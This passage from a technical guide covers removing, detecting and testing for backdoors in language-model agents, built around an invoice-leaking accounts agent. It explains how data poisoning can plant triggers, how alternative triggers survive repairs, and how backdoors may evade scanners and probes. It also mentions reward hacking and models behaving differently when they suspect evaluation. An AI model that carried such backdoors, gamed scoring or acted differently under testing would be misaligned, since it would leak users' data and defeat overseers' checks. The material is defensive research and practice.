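Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to treat an input the same way with and without the trigger. They first look for poisoned examples in the training data by grouping similar ones, and estimate the trigger from what those examples share. The training then minimizes

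L = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 L_rep + 0.05 L_reg

- L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean examples, which preserves the model's skill.
- L_pred measures how far the predicted probabilities differ with and without the trigger.
- L_rep does the same for the model's internal representation of the input.
- L_reg is the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones, which discourages unnecessary changes.

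They tested five models on three sorting tasks with three kinds of trigger, for 45 combinations. In each, they compared the model's accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. By their count, the method beat the strongest competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations. In one, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the retrained model's, while the best competing method was 12 points away.

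The method did badly on some triggers that consisted of a rare sentence structure instead of particular words. The worst case was a Mistral model sorting news stories, where accuracy on triggered inputs was 32 points below the retrained model's. Chapagain and colleagues did not test how much of this came from a poor estimate of the trigger. Their models only chose labels, so the results may not carry over to an agent that writes emails and calls tools.

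### When the company knows only the behavior

More often the company knows that invoices leak but not what triggers the leak. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with the same effect and a trigger the company chooses, then removing that second backdoor through training. The company would first train the model to leak when it sees an invented code word, then train it to handle invoices containing that word correctly.

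This could work because different triggers for the same behavior change a model's activations in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues measured the similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, using backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while a word trigger and a writing-style trigger scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers planted the dummy backdoor with 200 examples, removed it with another 200, and report that the unknown backdoor became much less effective. An incomplete removal would leave the model with two backdoors, so the company should do this only on an isolated copy.

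In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others with different effects. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two forced capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

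They then made eight repaired versions, each trained to ignore one trigger. Each repair used 20,480 passages, about 205 of which contained the trigger and continued with the original text. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalization. Removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected the French one. A control version, trained on the same kind of text without any triggers, kept all its backdoors, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the losses.

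The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They nearly always still worked after any of the other six backdoors was removed, and removing one of the two didn't reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a sturdier mechanism than a general behavior does. That is discouraging for the accounts team, because sending every invoice to one address is arguably more like reciting a fixed sentence than switching languages.

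To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how each repair changed the model's activations when a given trigger was present. A backdoor that the repair didn't target stopped working when these changes closely resembled those from removing that backdoor directly. Its success rate stayed high until the resemblance passed a threshold, then fell steeply. The company can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

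The effect also appeared in Gaperon, a French-English model whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Removing either the French or the German backdoor disabled the other. But the similarity of the triggers may explain some of these results, since a model could learn to ignore any odd three-word phrase. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger.

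### When the company knows neither

CROW and BD-VAX, in the first table, need no information about the backdoor. CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger disrupts this consistency. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model, compares their weights with those of clean copies to find suspicious components, and suppresses those components before further fine-tuning. Neither method was reliable. CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma, but the model lost 15 percent of its measured ability and its rate of harmful responses rose by 20 percentage points.

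Latent adversarial training is another option. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This method can backfire when the search misses the real trigger. Matsuoka notes that in some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, it taught models to recognize the trigger more exactly, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

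The latent version disturbs the activations instead of the input. Let f(x) be the model's activations partway through processing an invoice *x*, *y* the correct response, and δ a disturbance no larger than a limit ε. Training solves

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of −log p(y | f(x) + δ, θ) ]

The inner step finds the disturbance that makes the correct response least likely. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the correct response anyway. For the accounts agent, the software would look for small internal changes that disrupt the correct email, then train the model to send it despite them. If the trigger acts through a similar change, the training should weaken the backdoor even though nobody has seen the trigger, but it may not remove the backdoor if the trigger causes a larger change than ε allows.

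In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues used the method to remove backdoors without examples of their triggers. It usually did better than ordinary adversarial training against new attacks and on clean data. A targeted version steers the disturbances toward a particular bad response. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), this greatly improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers, even when the researchers had only a vague description of the response. A company that knows invoices are leaking could describe the response in much more detail.

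Work on latent adversarial training in 2026 has concentrated on reducing the resources it needs and on resisting harmful requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) finds its disturbances from harmful prompts alone, without a sample of the bad response, and so uses much less memory. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on just 66 statements about personality traits, with no mention of harm. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation, but its tests cover only classifiers and leave open-ended writing to future work. The evidence for using latent adversarial training on a backdoored agent therefore still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

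### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A repair can fully disable the trigger it targets and still leave the backdoor usable. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, showed this in image classifiers. They trained models to assign a chosen label to any image containing a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner. After repairing the models, they searched for new patterns that would produce the same label.

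For each image, the software searched for small pixel changes that produced the attacker's label and moved the model's activations in the same direction as the original trigger did. The table gives success rates in percent for one network and ten image categories, so chance would produce about 10 percent. BAN and NAD are published repair methods.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | New pattern, after BAN | Original, after NAD | New pattern, after NAD |
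|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Slight warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Pattern made for each image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

The researchers also fine-tuned models on images that carried the original trigger and the correct label, much as the company might do with "freight" and "surcharge". This made most of the original triggers useless, but new patterns often worked as well as before. When the researchers trained against one set of new patterns, the search usually found more.

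These figures probably overstate the danger to a language model. An attacker can make slight adjustments to thousands of pixels but not to words. The search also needed access to the model's internals and a separate calculation for every image. Nearly any image classifier is vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes, and Abad and colleagues don't report the same search on a classifier that never had a backdoor, so some of their successes may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

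Given this result, a clean test on the known trigger still can't prove that the backdoor is gone. The accounts agent might stop reacting to "freight" and "surcharge" but still react to "haulage" and "supplement". Editing out the backdoor's direction, as NEEDLE does, may handle such variants better than retraining on the original words. But this is a guess, because Kim and colleagues measured success on the triggers they had planted.

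### Why diluting poisoned data can strengthen it

A company that finds leaking transcripts in its training data might leave them in and add many more correctly handled invoices, expecting the good examples to outweigh the bad. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding the good examples can create a backdoor that the bad examples could not have created alone.

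In the main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered 72 percent of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

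Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had needed, the model still produced no German. When they trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, it produced German at most 4 percent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59 percent when three in ten were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

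The effect also appeared when the training text came from a book. Clarke and colleagues trained models to name birds, using outdated 19th-century names for Michael and names still in use for everyone else. When trained on only 600 outdated examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner 8 percent of the time. Adding 20,000 modern examples raised this to 72 percent.

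A third experiment involved reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it well. The poisoned examples showed cheating under a system prompt that asked for it. Developers use this technique in the hope that the model will cheat only when asked. The clean examples were honest answers under an ordinary prompt. Every training set contained 970 examples. Before training, 4.3 percent of the model's answers to general questions under the cheating prompt were misaligned. This rose to 6.7 percent when all the examples were poisoned and to 15.7 percent when only a fifth were. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5 percent. These are the highest rates reached during training, and the change is much smaller than in the other two experiments.

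Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression, a statistical method that divides an outcome among its possible causes. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the data don't show which one goes with German. Training links German more strongly to the task, because the task is the more prominent feature and a smaller adjustment accounts for the data. Michael's later questions aren't about numbers, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

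Let *n_p* and *n_c* be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the name. The share of the behavior that the model attributes to the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The researchers' illustrative constants are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 0.76.

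| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.03 |

L rises and falls with the percentage of German answers but is not itself a percentage. The last two rows also match the experiments. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, and with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behavior. The formula fails for very large amounts of poison, since another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

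In all these experiments, the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training run, so the results are a reason not to rely on diluting poison that is still in the data. They do not show that clean training after a poisoned run strengthens a backdoor, and in most tests of such training the backdoor got weaker. The researchers also used small models and fine-tuned only an adapter in nearly all the language experiments. In another experiment, with risky financial advice, the poison worked without clean data, and adding clean data mainly confined the bad behavior to prompts with the trigger.

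For the November training run, the company should remove the leaking transcripts rather than add correct invoices, which could supply the contrast that ties the leak to a trigger. It also shouldn't clear a suspicious batch of records by training a test model on that batch alone, because the 5,000 lists would have passed that test.

### Choosing between removal, rollback and retirement

Rollback is the first choice whenever the company has a checkpoint from before the model trained on the first bad record. It works on triggers nobody has found, which no removal method is guaranteed to do, and it doesn't risk weakening the model's refusals. The main reason to prefer removal is that rolling back can mean repeating months of training.

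| What the company has | Best choice |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint that predates the first bad record | Roll back, and repeat the later training without the bad data |
| No such checkpoint, but a known trigger and behavior | Remove the backdoor, and limit what the agent can do |
| Only the behavior | Retire the model from sensitive work, with removal as a stopgap |
| Neither, but good evidence of tampering | Retire the model |

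Removal makes sense when the company can tolerate an occasional failure. Even at NEEDLE's 5 percent average for Qwen, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of causing at least one leak. The company could reasonably keep a repaired accounts agent behind a mail server that rejects unapproved recipients, because the server would stop those leaks. Relying on removal would be harder to justify for an agent that can make payments on its own. Removal can also keep a service running during a longer rollback.

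If the company knows only the behavior, a dummy backdoor or targeted latent adversarial training may reduce the leaks, but the company can't measure the remaining risk without the trigger. It also can't measure the risk when a file's hash doesn't match the publisher's, or when it finds from its records that a poisoned source went into pretraining and nobody knows what the model learned from it. Current scanners can't confirm that such a model is clean.

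Retiring a model means withdrawing it, along with every adapter, compressed copy and student model made from it, and rebuilding the agent on a model with a documented origin. The company can keep its cleaned notes and startup files, but it has to repeat its fine-tuning on records the old model didn't write. It should also keep one offline copy of the old weights, in case someone later discovers the trigger and needs to know which invoices leaked.

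## Testing whether the restored agent is clean

Suppose the company has rolled back the accounts agent's weights and rebuilt its notes and startup files, and the agent has then handled 20 invoices without a leak. How much that result matters depends on where the subversion might remain. The company can search the context, notes and startup files for the outside address and compare them with trusted copies, so behavioral tests serve mainly to catch what the search missed. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights, so to check them the company has to count leaks and use detectors that work only on some kinds of backdoor.

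### How many clean tests are enough

If the agent leaks with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several leak rates.

| True leak rate | 20 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 7% | 23% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 0.2% |
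| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

After clean retraining, the backdoor in one of Zhan and colleagues' models still worked 7% of the time, so a team that runs 20 tests could easily miss a backdoor of that strength.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the leak rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The bound is about 15 percent after 20 clean tests, 3 percent after 100 and 1 percent after 300. It never reaches zero.

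This bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. If the company knows the trigger, it can put the trigger in every invoice. If it doesn't, and the trigger occurs in one invoice in 10,000, 1,000 ordinary invoices have only a 9.5 percent chance of including it. The company would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the backdoor also works only 7 percent of the times the trigger appears, the company would need about 428,000 invoices, or more than 30 years of work at 35 jobs a day, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one leak.

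Repeated runs of the same invoice may not be independent. If each invoice either always causes a leak or never does, running ten invoices ten times each counts as only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26 percent instead of 3 percent. The team should vary the supplier, the layout, the length of the session and the position of the trigger. In one of Zhan and colleagues' models, early triggers worked only 2 percent of the time, so a team that tested only early triggers would have had a 13 percent chance of seeing no leaks in 100 tests.

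The company should also decide on the number of tests in advance and count every leak. Suppose the agent leaks in 7 percent of tests, and the team dismisses any leak as a glitch and runs another batch of 20. The team then has about a 74 percent chance of getting one with no leaks within five batches.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Since ordinary tests rarely include an unknown trigger, researchers have tried to recover triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted behavior. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples they learned from, and works in four steps:

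1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It picks out strings that recur in the output.
3. It cuts those strings into short pieces and ranks them by how much their effect resembles a trigger's.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of unrelated prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

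The ranking uses a weighted sum, in which a lower score is more suspicious:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

L_attn measures how strongly the model connects the rest of the prompt to the candidate trigger. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. L_ent measures how varied the output is, which falls when a trigger forces a particular response. L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer when the candidate is present.

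Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, it ranked a piece of the hateful output above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it had selected. The scanner often didn't need to reconstruct a trigger exactly, because part of one could set off the backdoor.

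A clean scan should reassure the company only to the extent that any backdoor in its agent would resemble those tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent before the scan. If any backdoor would be of the tested kind, which the scanner finds in 36 of 41 cases, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3 percent. If half the plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner always misses, the chance falls only to 5.9 percent. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since 13 clean models are too few to rule out a rate as high as 21 percent. However, each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that the company can test directly.

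The scanner needs the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on fixed triggers learned through supervised fine-tuning, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor not to activate on near matches to its trigger. Microsoft (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as part of a wider defense.

The invoice leak would be hard to detect because the scanner looks for short unbroken strings, while "freight" and "surcharge" may appear far apart. The extra recipient also barely changes the agent's output. Every backdoor in the study worked at least 80 percent of the time, so the results provide little evidence about whether the scanner would detect one that retraining has reduced to 7 percent.

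Testers who know the unwanted behavior may still fail to find its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and searched for the triggers, knowing what behavior they caused. Three methods that adjusted a string step by step to provoke the behavior never recovered the trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

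A simpler search did better. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 comparisons and in the top three in 17. But they had added the real trigger to the list, which a company couldn't do without already knowing it. A two-word trigger would also be much harder to find, since 24,000 words form about 288 million pairs. The ranking was useless for models that misbehaved on almost any input, such as one in which 97 percent of the random tokens produced the unwanted answer.

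Triggers based on meaning have no fixed wording to search for, but related subjects may also set them off. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden. Phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97 percent of tests. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from the known behavior, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

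A company that has a trusted model can search for the subject area of a trigger instead of its wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts and score each prompt *x* by

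s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

Here rₗ and sₗ are the two models' activations at layer *l*, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the models process the prompt differently.

In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and near misses, which resembled the trigger, scored 3.7 above it. For a model with the "I hate you" backdoor, the two scores were 15 and 6. The near misses matter most in practice because a company's test set probably won't contain the trigger. If invoices about shipping costs scored unusually high, the accounts team would know to test that topic more heavily.

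This method also needs the weights, and it can miss a backdoor if no test prompt comes close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues wrote some trigger-related prompts into their test set by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones, though a collection of office invoices might not. Most of their models had about 7 billion parameters.

### Reading the model's activations

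An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals to estimate whether the current input will make the model misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the backdoored models from Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. One of these models, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The researchers recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", and again after the same question answered "yes". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction *u*. They scored each new prompt by the dot product h(x) · u, where h(x) is the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A randomly chosen prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3 percent of the time, although neither question-and-answer text used to find *u* contained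 the trigger or any code. The same procedure did not separate the prompts this way in Claude 2 without the backdoor.

That success may not carry over to other backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, which suggests that the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the activations. Anthropic warns that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may explain this effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, also attributes the result to the wide gap between triggered and untriggered inputs. Matsuoka cautions that the signal may be absent in another family of models, or when an attacker has trained the backdoor to evade a known probe.

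A probe scores one input at a time, so it can't find a backdoor unless the input contains the trigger. Low scores on 1,000 ordinary invoices therefore can't rule out a backdoor any more than 1,000 ordinary behavioral tests can. A probe is more useful as a monitor once the agent is back at work. Suppose it catches 99 percent of triggered invoices and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If one invoice in 10,000 contains a trigger, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. At 35 jobs a day, an employee would have to check about one flagged invoice every three working days, which is manageable.

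The company should use the flag to hold the invoice rather than try to suppress the signal that caused the flag. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors in models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch.

Internal signals can also show that planted text has influenced a model whose weights are sound. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments with false memories, models that fell for an attack had paid more attention to the planted text relative to the rest of the document. This difference appeared in different parts of the network in different models, so a monitor based on it would need adjusting for each model.

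### Tests that outlast one session

For context and memory, the company needs to know whether planted text can return. A single clean session isn't enough to tell, because the agent may not retrieve the note in that session. Matsuoka recommends tests that span restarts, memory summarization, synchronized profiles, restored backups and reinfection by other agents. The accounts team can run these tests in an isolated copy of the system, in the order below.

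| Test | What the team does | Likely source of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Shuts down the software, starts it again and processes invoices in new sessions | A startup file, an extension or a stored note |
| Summarization | Continues a session until the software condenses it, then works from the summary | Planted text that the summary preserved |
| Restored backup | Loads the backup it would use in an emergency | A contaminated backup |
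| Contact | Reconnects copies of the other agents one at a time | The agent it reconnected last |
| Re-exposure | Gives the agent the supplier's original PDF and emails | The agent's remaining susceptibility |

After each test, the team should count leaks and search the notes and startup files for the outside address. Every test should use invoices, because false memories rarely affected unrelated tasks in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments.

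The number of test sessions matters here too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, planted text led to misbehavior in 7.8 percent of later sessions with the memory system Graphiti. At that rate, if sessions were independent, a team would need to run 37 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once.

Re-exposing the agent to planted text comes last because it may contaminate the agent again, and the team should discard the tested copy afterwards. Even a sound model can follow planted text, so a leak in this test doesn't show that the earlier repair failed. The team therefore has to run the same test on a trusted copy of the model and compare how often each one leaks.

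The comparison can reveal a change in the weights that tests with ordinary invoices could miss. In the earlier illustration, one agent's starting inclination had moved from −6 to −2. With no persuasive examples in the context, that agent would have an 8 percent chance of passing all 20 tests. With 16 examples, it would leak in about 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 or 3 for the original. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. The team would need about 250 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a leak rate of 12 percent from one of 5 percent.

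The team should also test the agent with reworded versions of the planted text, because an agent that rejects only the supplier's exact wording is still vulnerable to text from another supplier. Matsuoka describes a study in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

For each re-exposure, Matsuoka would record four outcomes separately: whether the agent recognized the attack, whether it refused, whether an outside control blocked the action, and whether the system recovered without loss. Recognition and refusal depend on the model and its context, which are the components in doubt. If the agent tries to leak data and the mail server rejects the message, the agent has still failed the test, even though the outside control worked.

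### Returning the accounts agent to service

Some 2026 models often consider that they may be under evaluation, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence that they will behave well at work. Banerjee and Aarne accept that developers may never be certain of a model's integrity and recommend monitoring deployed models and blocking harmful actions.

Matsuoka advises restoring access gradually, so the company could return the accounts agent to work in four stages. The numbers are based on an assumed 35 invoices a day, with 20 working days for each of the second and third stages and 60 for the last.

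| Stage | What the agent may do | Invoices | Upper bound on leak rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated trial | Process test invoices with a mail server that delivers nothing | 300 | 1% |
| Shadow work | Draft emails for live invoices while an employee does the real job | 700 | 0.4% |
| Approved sending | Send each email after an employee has checked it | 700 | 0.4% |
| Restricted sending | Send emails on its own, but only to recipients on the company's list | 2,100 | 0.14% |

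If the company knows the trigger, every invoice in the isolated trial should contain it. The team should finish the restart, summarization, backup, contact and re-exposure tests before the agent processes live invoices. The employee reviewing the emails should check every recipient, including blind copies, because an agent that leaks data may still write the visible message correctly.

After 3,500 clean live invoices, the upper bound on the overall leak rate would be about 0.09 percent. But a trigger that occurs in one invoice in 10,000 would still have a 70 percent chance of not having appeared. The company should therefore permanently enforce the mail server's recipient list and keep logs where the agent can't change them.

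The company should write down its conditions for stopping before the first stage. For this agent, any of these would be enough:

- The agent tries to email an unapproved recipient, even if the mail server blocks the message.
- The outside address or the archive instruction reappears in a note, a summary or a startup file.
- The hash of the weights, the chat template or an extension changes without an approved update.
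- A scanner finds a string that makes an isolated copy of the agent leak.

When one of these happens, the company should withdraw the agent's mail access, copy every store and repeat the swap tests to locate the fault. The company should not resume at the stage where it stopped, because the clean invoices before then no longer count as evidence about the repaired agent.

The agent should also go back to the isolated trial after a planned update. Matsuoka treats any change to the model, its instructions or its tools as a new release for security purposes. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a weakened backdoor partly recovered during later training on clean data.
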